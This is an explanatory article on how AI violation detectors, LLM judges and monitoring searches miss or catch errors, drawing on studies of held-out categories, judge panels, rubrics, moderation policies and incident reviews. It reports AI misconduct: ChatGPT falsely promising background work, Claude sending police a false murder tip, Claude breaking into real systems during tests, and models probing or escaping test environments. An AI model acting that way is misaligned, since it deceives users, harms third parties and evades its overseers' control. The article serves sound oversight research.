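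Researchers can measure the effect by leaving one kind of violation out of the training data and testing the detector on it. *WAtcher* (2026) does this for a monitor that warns of hazards in a robot's planned movements. On average, the monitor caught 61.3% of hazards of the kind left out, while a version trained on every kind caught 84.7%, though the two figures come from different test sets. Recall varied between kinds, probably in part because some resembled the remaining training examples more than others did. It was 78% for collisions with a table, when collisions with other objects stayed in the training data, but 44% for objects that slip gradually out of the robot's grip.

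Leaving a risk topic out of training does not always make a classifier worse at detecting it. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a classifier that had seen no examples of certain risk topics did about as well as the fully trained version on three of four topics. Its accuracy dropped markedly only on copyright violations, to 62.2%. The paper attributes these results to the classifier learning general signs of an unsafe request. A request to reproduce a copyrighted text may show few of them.

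### The evidence lies across several turns

A customer might ask a café's chatbot what is in the cart, mention a dairy allergy, and then tell the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. If the cart contains a latte, replying "Your order is confirmed" is a serious mistake. A detector that reads each reply separately will miss this mistake at any threshold that lets ordinary confirmations through.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this limit in a simulated customer-support desk. The study began with 100 correct runs by a scripted agent and created 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four of these kinds, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. An LLM judge that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching correct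 runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model received every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

Even when the judge could see everything, it missed most cases of another kind of fault, in which the reply contained an invented promise. It flagged only 9 of the 50 cases, although its instructions described this kind of fault. Mohammadi used four different promises, and the judge flagged one of them every time and the other three almost never. Listing a kind of error therefore doesn't guarantee good recall for it.

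### Precise rules tend to be narrow

Developers who want few false alarms keep only rules that rarely misfire, which favours rules for common, familiar errors. Suppose they want to be 95% sure that a rule's flags are right at least 90% of the time. Even if the rule makes no mistakes, they need 29 correct flags to show this, because a rule with 90% precision would get 29 in a row right about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). A kind of violation that appears only five times in the test data can't provide that evidence, however good the rule is. A broad rule such as "flag anything misleading" would produce enough flags, but too many would be wrong. The remaining rules are precise but miss violations that are rare, new or hard to define.

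In Mohammadi's study, a checker with eight rules raised no false alarms on the correct runs and caught every fault of four of the six kinds, but it caught none of the other two. In one of these, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. Mohammadi then added a rule that required the steps in a fixed sequence, and it caught all 50 of these faults without flagging any correct run.

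However, the correct runs all followed one script, so a rule requiring that script was very unlikely to flag them by mistake. On runs by a real agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the eight rules had passed. Some of those 27 may have broken the procedure, but a developer who puts precision first would probably drop the rule and lose its 50 catches.

### An ordering agent and its judge

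*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined the automatic quality checks of a commercial chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The test client was a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English and Mandarin. The chatbot searches the menu, changes the cart and is supposed to place an order only after explicit confirmation.

A program generated test conversations, or "rounds", most with five to nine customer messages. They covered 34 scenario families, such as large groups, strict diets and cancellations. An LLM judge gave each round a pass or fail in three categories: brand voice, personalisation and understanding of the customer's intent. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate determined whether the whole round passed.

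To establish ground truth, reviewers read the full transcripts and the chatbot's actions. They counted a fault as a "pattern" only if it recurred across rounds, scenario families or languages.

| Rounds | Confirmed by human review | Caught automatically | Recall (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | 9 patterns | 2 | 22% (6–55%) |
| 166–265 | 23 defects | 0 | 0% (0–14%) |

The paper's title comes from a running estimate of about 18% across batches, which its authors treat only as a rough guide. Judging by the round numbers, the smaller batch is part of the larger one, so the rows are not independent evidence. The gate passed all 100 rounds of the larger batch, so the two patterns in the top row probably came from the judge's low scores, which the system logs separately.

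The larger batch also revealed seven more patterns. A later review of 160 other rounds raised 147 suspected problems, and a verifier with instructions to refute them confirmed 85. These produced another 14 patterns, for a total of 30:

| Kind of problem | Patterns | Matching category in the judge's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the cart, quantities or earlier messages | 8 | None |
| Product knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Intent, in part |
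| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Confirmation and budget rules | 3 | None |
| Recovery after an interruption or an odd request | 2 | None |
| Allergies and items out of stock | 2 | None |

Half of the 30 patterns had no category, including the mistakes most likely to harm a customer, such as ignoring an allergy.

### Noticing, recording and acting

A missing category doesn't mean that the judge failed to see the problem. To catch a violation, a system has to notice it, record it in a form that counts and act on the record, so

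recall = P(notice) × P(record, once noticed) × P(act, once recorded)

If a judge detects 80% of violations, records half of those as failures, and the gate acts on 90% of the recorded failures, overall recall is 36%. If the gate never acts, overall recall is zero, no matter how many violations the judge detects.

In the ordering system, the gate failed a round only if the chatbot crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded check. It did not use the judge's scores or notes. In a set of 220 rounds, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none. By a keyword count, 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the state of the cart. The judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice, apparently because no other category fit better. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the chatbot had not answered. It passed all 144 rounds in which the chatbot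 answered and the judge wrote a note about quality.

The 0% recall therefore mostly reflects how engineers connected the parts, and is weak evidence about what LLM judges can notice. The notes also complicate the explanation that detectors miss errors because the evidence is spread across several turns. Zhang, Wang and Lei rate the system's detection as medium for faults visible in one reply, such as a made-up statistic, and as very low or nearly absent for several faults that depend on earlier messages. But most of the judge's notes concerned confirmation and the cart, which usually involve earlier messages.

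Nobody checked how many of the 125 notes were right, so their precision is unknown, but a side experiment suggests it may be low. Two annotators labelled 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One found a defect in 15 rounds and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so together they found defects in 20% of the rounds. The judge wrote notes on 57% of its rounds. If the two sets of rounds are similar, at most about 35% of the notes belong to rounds in which either annotator would have seen a defect. The annotators missed some defects, so the maximum share of correct notes may be higher. Still, a gate that acted on every note could block many good conversations.

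The study covers one company's system, and the counts are small. Only one analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The program that generated the conversations also over-represented scenarios with many dependent steps, so recall on ordinary customers' conversations might be higher.

A judge can also notice an error and still pass it, even if its only task is to say whether something is wrong. In Ghafouri's study of agents that work with medical records, nine of 40 explanations for a "safe" verdict acknowledged that the agent had reported a value that contradicted the patient's record.

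### Do more judges help?

Suppose that three judges each perform like the detector at the strict threshold, and that they make their mistakes independently. The result depends on how the developer combines their verdicts:

| | Recall on listed errors | Recall on unlisted errors | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 5% | 99 |
| Flag if at least two agree | 97% | 0.7% | Fewer than 1 |
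| Flag if any judge does | 99.9% | 14% | About 297 |

A majority vote among judges raises recall on errors that each judge usually catches and lowers it on errors that each judge usually misses. Overall recall rises from 64.5% to 68% and precision is almost perfect, but the system loses nearly all of its ability to catch unlisted errors. Flagging an output whenever any judge flags it catches far more unlisted errors, almost as many as the loose threshold did, with less than a third of the false flags. This advantage depends on the judges catching errors independently, because if they all catch the same 5% of unlisted errors, combining them doesn't raise recall on those errors.

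Real judges share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of texts that people had rated. Three LLM judges from different companies gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items. They gave that answer 50.3% of the time on other items with the same question and the same human rating, which is an estimate of the rate if errors were independent. For another model of the same type, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The researchers also pooled the judges' verdicts into juries, and the typical jury never did significantly better than the most accurate single judge.

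Some of these errors may be disputable. Most of the texts had several human raters, and on those texts the raters disagreed with each other in 62 of the 72 cases where Jev made a confident error. The study also tested the scoring of essays, dialogues and other answers, not the detection of violations. Jev and the LLM judges were harsher than the human raters on most of the sets, and in a violation detector, shared harshness would cause shared false alarms, not shared misses. The study is therefore good evidence that judges err together, but only indirect evidence that they overlook the same unlisted violations.

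A formula from survey statistics, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies to judge panels, shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of extra judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about as much as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The nine judges in that study had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and some of the items are hard for people too. Choosing models from different companies is not a reliable cure. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries of mixed model families still did worse than independent judges would when they shared a prompt.

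Ghafouri's study, which is closer to violation detection, compared the majority vote of six judges with the average judge. When agents misreported a value from the record, the average judge caught 49% of the errors, but the majority vote caught only 35%. The majority vote did better for most other kinds of error.

Adding a different type of detector helped more. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of all the planted errors, and combining it with a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. The checker caught 70% of the misreported values, the kind of error the judges caught least often. However, the checker's rules covered most of the eight kinds of error that Ghafouri planted, so the 97% mainly measures recall on listed errors. The study also can't show how many false alarms the checker would add, because a run had to pass the checker to count as correct.

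### What general judges catch without a list

Some evidence suggests that a capable general model catches many errors that no rule covers. Ghafouri's checker had no rule for a wrong medical code, such as an order for the wrong test, and caught none of the 60 cases. The LLM judges caught 95% on average. They did about as well when asked only whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely as when given a detailed safety checklist. However, the judges had to name the type of each error they found, so they may have had hints even without the checklist.

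Farrow and colleagues compared general and detailed rubrics on another set of medical answers, each paired with a version that contained a false claim. The general rubric used the same 12 criteria, such as medical accuracy, for every question. The detailed rubrics listed facts specific to each question. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%.

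| Grader | General rubric | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (small model) | 58% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 (stronger model) | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, hardest third or so of the pairs | 64% | 79% |

The stronger model could largely replace the missing list with its own knowledge, except on the hardest pairs. The comparison also gave the detailed rubrics an advantage, because the model that wrote them had access to the research summaries behind the correct answers.

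Results for images are harder to interpret. *SafeVision* (2025) tested image checkers on eight categories absent from its own training data, including gambling and cults. General models that read images and text did much better than two existing specialised checkers. But each model received a written policy and four examples, so the categories had been listed by the time the models classified the images.

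The main drawback of general judges is false alarms. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a judge without a checklist caught 76.0% of summaries that contradicted their source and passed 91.1% of the consistent ones. On a set of answers with invented content, it caught 88.1% and passed 80.6% of the faithful answers. These recalls are high for a judge with no list of errors. If the judge performed as it did on the summaries, it would catch 760 of the 1,000 violations in the hypothetical case, compared with 645 for the strict detector, but it would also raise about 8,800 false flags instead of 99, for a precision of 8%.

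## How can kinds of violation that nobody listed be found?

A judge without a checklist can catch many unlisted errors, but if its precision is 8%, using it as a filter would withhold more than eleven good answers for every bad one. It can still be useful in a search for new kinds of violation, because a false alarm there withholds nothing. A person or a second model reads the flagged output and dismisses it. The search is meant to add new categories to the specification, and a few clear examples are usually enough for that.

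A search can therefore miss most individual violations and still succeed. Suppose that a kind of violation occurs m times in a collection of outputs, and that the search catches each case with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − r)^m

The loose detector in the earlier example caught 15% of unlisted errors, which is poor for a filter. But if one unlisted kind occurs 20 times, the same recall gives a 96% chance of finding at least one case. If the search can't detect a kind at all, its recall for that kind is zero, and so is the chance of finding it. A good search therefore needs a signal that doesn't depend on a list of known violations.

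The rule used for flags also gives a much lower threshold here. Checking a find might take 10 minutes, a false alarm takes no further time, and discovering a new kind of violation might save 1,000 minutes of later trouble. The threshold is then 10/1,000, so a find is worth reading even if it has only a 1% chance of revealing something new. But the fiftieth example of the same fault reveals almost nothing, so grouping similar finds before people read them saves time.

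### Searching for conversations that upset users

People often react when a chatbot fails them, even if they can't tell what went wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses these reactions to look for unlisted faults in ChatGPT. The method has three steps:

1. Judges, which are reasoning models, read past conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They pick out those in which the user's mood worsens.
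2. For each one, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change. It explains the problem, quotes evidence from the conversation and describes the apparent effect on the user.
3. Models group the diagnoses and summarise each group.

Nobody tells the judges which faults to expect. OpenAI uses a user's mood only to choose conversations for closer study. It does not train ChatGPT to keep users cheerful, because such training could reward flattery.

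In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran it and reported, with surprise and annoyance, that all the data was gone. A detector given only ChatGPT's reply would have received working code that fitted one reading of the request, but not the user's reaction, which showed that this reading was wrong.

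In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours, asked it to hurry and grew more frustrated. Eventually ChatGPT admitted that it could not work in the background. The judge inferred that the promises were false because ChatGPT had contradicted them.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is a weak signal by itself. If it occurs in 10% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, then selecting on mood would pick out 10,000 of every 100,000 conversations, including 200 of the 1,100 with violations. That is a precision of 2% and a recall of 18%. Precision therefore depends mainly on the second step, in which the judge has to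 distinguish conversations where ChatGPT was at fault from those where the user's mood worsened for other reasons.

Sheahan does not say whether people or judges identified the violations counted in this ratio. If judges did, they may have been more likely to report a violation by ChatGPT when the user ended up upset, which would make the ratio too high.

To check the method, OpenAI compared the judges' diagnoses of three of its models. The judges found that GPT-5 had more tone problems than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These differences matched complaints on social media and OpenAI's release notes, so the judges were evidently responding to real features of the models. But a comparison with known differences can't measure how many unknown faults the judges miss.

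### How good are the judges?

Sheahan also tested the judges on a fixed set of conversations, some from real traffic and some from testers trying to provoke bad behaviour. Each judge rated the severity of every problem it found from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe). Of three OpenAI models, GPT-5 gave severity scores closest to human experts' labels, followed by the older o3 and then o1, the oldest. The F1 scores had the same order, and Sheahan attributes the gains mainly to better recall. Letting a judge reason for longer also helped, though less than using a more capable model. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, was not good enough for this kind of audit.

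Problems were far more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic. F1 falls as problems become rarer, so the judges would score lower on ordinary traffic. Their ranking is more likely to carry over than their scores. Sheahan gives no estimate of recall on ordinary traffic. To get one, people would have to read a random sample that included conversations in which the user stayed content.

The method's main weakness is that it misses violations that don't annoy the user during the conversation. Jake Moffatt had no reason to be annoyed with Air Canada's chatbot while they were talking, because its answer was good news. He was harmed later, when the airline refused the refund. Users may also enjoy flattery that misleads them, or never learn that a figure was wrong.

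Harm to other people is just as easy to miss. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT advised a user against asking another person for money, then wrote a polished message requesting a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The possible victim was not in the conversation. Sheahan calls the catch fortunate, because the search found the conversation only because the draft messages were full of distress, which the judge took for the user's own.

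A team can reduce these gaps by adding searches that start from other signals, such as refunds, complaints made weeks later or reports from people outside the conversation. A small random sample also helps because it doesn't depend on any signal, though it will usually miss the rarest kinds of violation.

### From a find to a rule

A find protects nobody until the detector can recognise similar cases. The steps in between are roughly these:

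1. **Collect odd cases.** Judges and reviewers need a free-text field for problems that fit no category. Someone also has to read the notes, which the gate in the food-ordering system ignored.
2. **Group them by fault.** A language model can do the first sorting. Grouping by subject is less useful, because a false promise about a spreadsheet and one about a holiday plan are the same fault. Cases that fit no group deserve a look too, since a new kind of violation may have appeared only once.
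3. **Have people confirm the groups.** They read a few cases from each and decide whether the behaviour is wrong. A second model can first try to refute each find, as in the food-ordering study.
4. **Write a rule.** If the behaviour is bad but the specification doesn't forbid it, whoever owns the specification has to change that first.
5. **Run the rule on old outputs.** This shows how often the fault occurred before anyone noticed it, and how often the rule misfires.
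6. **Add the rule to the detector.** The team can start by recording its flags without acting on them, and keep the confirmed cases as a test for later versions.

A first rule for catching ChatGPT's false promises of background work might be "flag any reply that promises to deliver something later". Suppose a team runs it on 100,000 old replies and it flags 240, of which people confirm 156 as violations, a precision of 65%. Many of the false alarms are emails that the assistant drafted for users, in which the promise is the user's own. The team adds an exception for drafts. The new version flags 165 replies, of which 152 are violations, so precision rises to 92%, but it misses four violations that the first version caught. Because the team wrote the exception after reading these replies, it should confirm the 92% on a fresh batch.

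Checking old outputs also helps with rare faults, which are left out of precise detectors for lack of evidence. A search may find only five cases of a new fault, too few to show that a rule is precise, but the archive of old outputs may contain many more.

Reading a rule's flags reveals its false alarms but not its misses. The rule above would miss "Check back in an hour", which makes the same false promise in other words. One precaution is to set aside some confirmed cases before writing the rule, then check whether it catches them. Adding rules can increase the detector's total false alarms, even if each rule is precise.

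### Criteria that change during grading

The third step depends on people recognizing a violation when they read one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work out what they count as an error only while grading. They asked nine developers to create automatic checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 had to name up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet and describe each in one sentence.

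The developers used a tool called EvalGen. They marked outputs as good or bad while a language model suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions for a judge. EvalGen then kept the checks that agreed best with the developers' marks.

Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, had required every name in an output to be a proper noun, but after they saw how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of most names only. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People have to grade outputs to discover the criteria they need for grading.

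One developer twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, just to stay consistent with earlier marks. Someone who later used those marks to measure a detector would count its correct verdicts as errors.

Developers can also agree on a criterion but mean different things by it. All the developers wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one developer wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the sign, so it was right for only one of them. More grading could not have fixed this, because every check the tool proposed was based on the same misunderstanding.

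When the nine developers inspected their finished checks on all 100 outputs, eight mainly looked at what the checks had flagged. Only one went through each output, which is how a person would notice bad outputs that the checks had passed. If this habit is common, teams will tend to fix false alarms and leave misses unfixed, even if they never decided to prioritize precision.

The study was small, each developer had at most 40 minutes, and the models are old. But its main finding is that people revise their criteria as they see outputs, and a better model would not necessarily change that. Teachers also revise their marking schemes as they see their students' mistakes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. A new model produces different outputs, so the criteria may change again.

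People should read some outputs before they settle on a rule. One developer suggested at least 20. Each time the rule changes, someone has to grade the earlier outputs again, or the labels will mix two standards.

Some changes of criteria can also be dangerous. The two developers who relaxed their rule on proper nouns did so after seeing what the model usually produced. This is harmless for a list of names, but a safety team that relaxed a rule because the model often broke it would reduce the number of recorded violations without changing the model's behavior. Counting the violations in old outputs under both versions of the rule would show the effect of the change.

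Shankar and colleagues also tested how much it helps when a person chooses the criteria. They compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that works without human choices, on two sets of outputs that they had graded themselves:

| Task | Tool | Checks | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |
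| Medical summaries | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical summaries | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |

For product descriptions, the human choice gave higher recall with fewer checks. Some of the checks SPADE wrote were too narrow, including one that tried to detect negative reviews by searching for phrases such as "never order". For medical summaries, both tools missed two thirds of the bad outputs. The limit on false alarms was 10% for medical summaries, but the researchers had to raise it to 40% for product descriptions before SPADE could find any acceptable set of checks.

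### Late discoveries at Anthropic

On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page with a form for tips, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

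Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions did not rule out filling in forms, so a detector built from them could easily have missed the false homicide tip that the model sent to the Philadelphia police website. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and notified the police on October 7, as reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had treated the tip as spam and had not investigated it.

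Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case and others into four categories, such as submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data. The company found the cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. The categories thus came from a search through old records, and no live detector seems to have caught the tip when Claude sent it.

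An earlier search at the company missed a violation because it left out some of the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the cases. The AI agent it had used to locate the transcripts had missed a set, which contained the fourth case, from January. Staff came across this set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Even a perfect judge would have missed the fourth case in the first scan, because it never received the transcript.

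Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and ran it in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second. A first stage that searches for conditions that make harm possible, rather than for particular harmful acts, can catch acts that nobody has described. But it misses any harm that doesn't need those conditions.

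The wider search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is weak evidence of high recall, since a search with a recall of only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so other incidents could look different. Anthropic discovered the police tip 19 days after it published this result. The company considers the tip much less severe, so it doesn't contradict the result, but a search for serious break-ins can't rule out other kinds of violation.

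Some of these finds have led to new detectors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic built further tools for the October cases, and that these blocked every case in the report when the company tested them. Because Anthropic built the tools in response to those cases, the test shows that they can stop a repetition, but it is poor evidence of how they would handle an action that nobody has seen yet.

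## Does a more detailed specification catch more violations?

Specifications grow as teams add a rule for each new kind of violation they find. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four social networks' moderation policies and found about 3,000 for Bluesky, 9,400 for X, 10,600 for TikTok and 26,300 for Meta. A longer policy can describe more violations, but depending on what the extra text does, it can also cause more false alarms or be harder for a detector to apply reliably.

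### Five kinds of detail

Suppose the whole specification for an airline's chatbot is "flag misleading answers". A developer could add detail in five ways:

| Added detail | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| More categories | "Also flag insults" | Higher coverage, higher recall if insults occur, some new false alarms |
| A sharper definition | "Misleading means contradicting the fare rules" | Higher precision, while recall may rise or fall |
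| Worked examples | A wrong reply about refunds next to a correct one | Higher recall on similar cases, and higher precision if some examples are acceptable replies |
| Exceptions | "Allow old fares if the reply labels them as old" | Higher precision, but lower recall if the detector misapplies them |
| Yes-or-no checks | "Does the reply give a deadline? Does the deadline match the fare rules?" | Higher recall on the points checked, more false alarms |

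Only new categories reliably raise coverage, because the other changes mostly describe violations that the specification already included. A sharper definition moves a category's boundary. Under the definition in the table, for example, a reply that leaves out an important fee no longer counts as misleading, because it doesn't contradict anything. Examples show a detector where a boundary lies when it is hard to describe. An exception normally only removes flags, so it can't raise recall.

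Splitting a broad question into separate checks makes the judge consider every point. A judge that gives one overall verdict may miss a wrong deadline in a polite, fluent reply. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Rao and Callison-Burch had their LLM judges assess one criterion at a time partly to avoid it.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a detector runs k checks and flags an output if any of them fires. If each check misfires on a share q of acceptable outputs, independently of the others, the detector's false-positive rate is

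1 − (1 − q)^k

If each of a detector's 40 checks wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs, the detector as a whole flags about 18% of them. Among 99,000 acceptable outputs, that is about 18,000 false flags, compared with 495 for a single check.

To keep the total at 1%, each check may misfire on only about 0.025% of acceptable outputs, one twentieth of the original rate. That requires a stricter threshold, which lowers recall. Suppose the scores of violations and of acceptable outputs follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 3.5 standard deviations apart. Reducing the misfire rate from 0.5% to 0.025% then lowers a check's recall from 82% to 51%.

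Real checks often misfire on the same outputs, which lowers the combined false-positive rate. If the 40 checks formed eight groups of five, and the checks within each group always misfired together, the rate would be 3.9% instead of 18%. But checks that misfire together probably also catch the same violations, so each adds less recall.

A second stage that checks each flag can help more. If it confirms 5% of the false flags and 90% of the true ones, the false-positive rate falls from 18% to 0.9% and recall falls from 82% to 74%. That recall is much higher than the 51% from stricter thresholds, although the second stage has to examine almost a fifth of all outputs.

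Weak evidence can also add up across rules. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a language model whether each of several statements about an exchange is true, such as "the request is harmful". It turns the model's preference for "True" over "False" into a probability, and a logic program applies the policy's rules to the results. If the program calculated the probability that at least one rule was broken, 24 independent rules at 5% each would give 71%, even though no single rule had much support. The system therefore compares only the highest rule probability with its threshold of 0.5. This stops weak scores from adding up, but having more rules still raises the chance that one of them wrongly scores above 0.5.

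Rubrics that add up points have the opposite problem, because every new criterion makes the others count for less. A reply that fails one criterion keeps 80% of the points if the rubric has five equally weighted criteria, but 97.5% if it has 40. If a judge flags only replies that score below 90%, the longer rubric lets a serious error through. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, treat this as a warning sign and calculate the highest score that a reply can keep after failing an essential criterion. They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. However, a panel of five experts simulated by a language model decided what was essential.

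### More categories

*Poly-Guard*, a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X, tests how well 19 existing detectors catch violations of rules from eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. An AI agent collected more than 150 policies from these domains, and a language model extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from the policies. Other models then wrote more than 100,000 examples, including texts that broke a given rule and acceptable texts on the same subject.

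On the social media part, the detectors had an average precision of 70% and an average recall of 48%. The benchmark paper concludes that detectors tend to favor precision over recall. But half of the examples are violations, so the two averages imply a false-positive rate of roughly 20%. In traffic with 1% violations, precision would be about 2%, so these detectors were not precise in any practical sense.

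As Meta broadened its LlamaGuard detector over successive versions, average F1 across 23 categories from Instagram's rules rose from 0.29 for the first version to 0.61 for the fourth. On misinformation, F1 rose from 0.05 to 0.69. On hate speech, which every version handled fairly well, it peaked at 0.78 in the third version and fell to 0.73 in the fourth. But on rules drawn from the EU's data protection law, LlamaGuard 2 caught 60% of the violations and LlamaGuard 4 caught only 3%.

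The versions also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of adding categories. It does suggest that wider coverage in one place can come with losses elsewhere.

Giving a fixed-category detector a longer policy helps only modestly. When Majumdar and colleagues gave LlamaGuard 4 Bluesky's complete policy instead of its own categories, its recall on random posts rose from 42% to 50% and its precision from 9% to 16%. With the same policy, the general model that Meta had built it from had 83% recall and 30% precision. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that detectors such as WildGuard, which don't take the policy as input, did much worse on custom policies, and that detectors trained to reason before answering did 3–4% better than those without such training.

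### The same detector with a short and a long policy

A cleaner test changes only the policy given to the detector. Majumdar and colleagues did this with Bluesky posts written by people, so the results may differ for the outputs of generative models. The detectors were general-purpose models that read text and images. Some prompts contained only definitions of the labels (242 words). Others added the principles behind the policy (1,574 words), detailed rules and exceptions (1,198 words), or both.

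In a sample of 1,000 random posts, people judged 2.7% to be unsafe. The detailed rules raised every model's F1 on this sample, by up to 25%, and roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. With only the definitions, the models had flagged far more posts than people did, so the extra detail mainly removed false alarms.

Recall probably fell, even though F1 rose. F1 can also be written as

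F1 = 2 × TP / (flags + violations)

Suppose there are 27 violations and the number of flags drops from 80 to 40. If all the lost flags were false, F1 would rise by 60%. If F1 rises by only 25%, from 0.42 to 0.525, the number of true flags must have dropped from about 22 to 18, and recall from 83% to 65%. The flag counts are invented, but whenever flags initially outnumber violations and then halve, a 25% gain in F1 means that recall fell.

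Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, tested whether a policy written by a language model is better than a one-sentence definition. Their system, Deep Policy Research, starts from the definition, searches the web for borderline cases, turns what it finds into rules and sorts them into sections. Two small models then used the result to classify texts in five categories, such as hate and self-harm. The table gives their average F1:

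| Guidance in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Six random examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Policy from OpenAI's general research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Policy from Deep Policy Research | 0.792 | 0.831 |

The long policies helped most where a short definition leaves much open to interpretation, as with harassment. For sexual content, they made little difference or worsened the results, since the definition alone already gave an F1 above 0.9. Qwen also performed slightly worse on average with one of the two long policies than with the one-sentence definition.

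The content of the rules mattered more in a second test, which used the advertising company Taboola's standards. For financial claims, F1 was 0.50 without a section on the subject, 0.55 with one sentence, 0.60 with the generated rules and 0.83 with rules written by the company's experts. The web has plenty of general advice about misleading financial advertisements, but it doesn't contain Taboola's requirements for disclaimers. A shortened version of the generated rules did almost as well on average as the full version, which means much of the added length was unnecessary.

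Effects were smaller in other tests. Chatterji and colleagues compared versions of their system with 4, 8, 16 and 24 statements to check. They used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look risky and 200 harmful ones. As the number of statements rose from 4 to 16, harmful answers fell from 2.0% to 0.5% and needless refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%. Going from 16 to 24 changed neither figure. The improvement amounts to three fewer harmful answers and five fewer needless refusals, so chance could explain all of it.

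Feng and colleagues found that policy length had almost no effect on AdaGuard's accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter version was right in 88.4% of cases with 51 to 100 rules, compared with 89.5% overall. However, the cases differed between length groups, and they had trained the model on policies padded with related rules that nobody had broken. A detector without such training might do worse on long policies.

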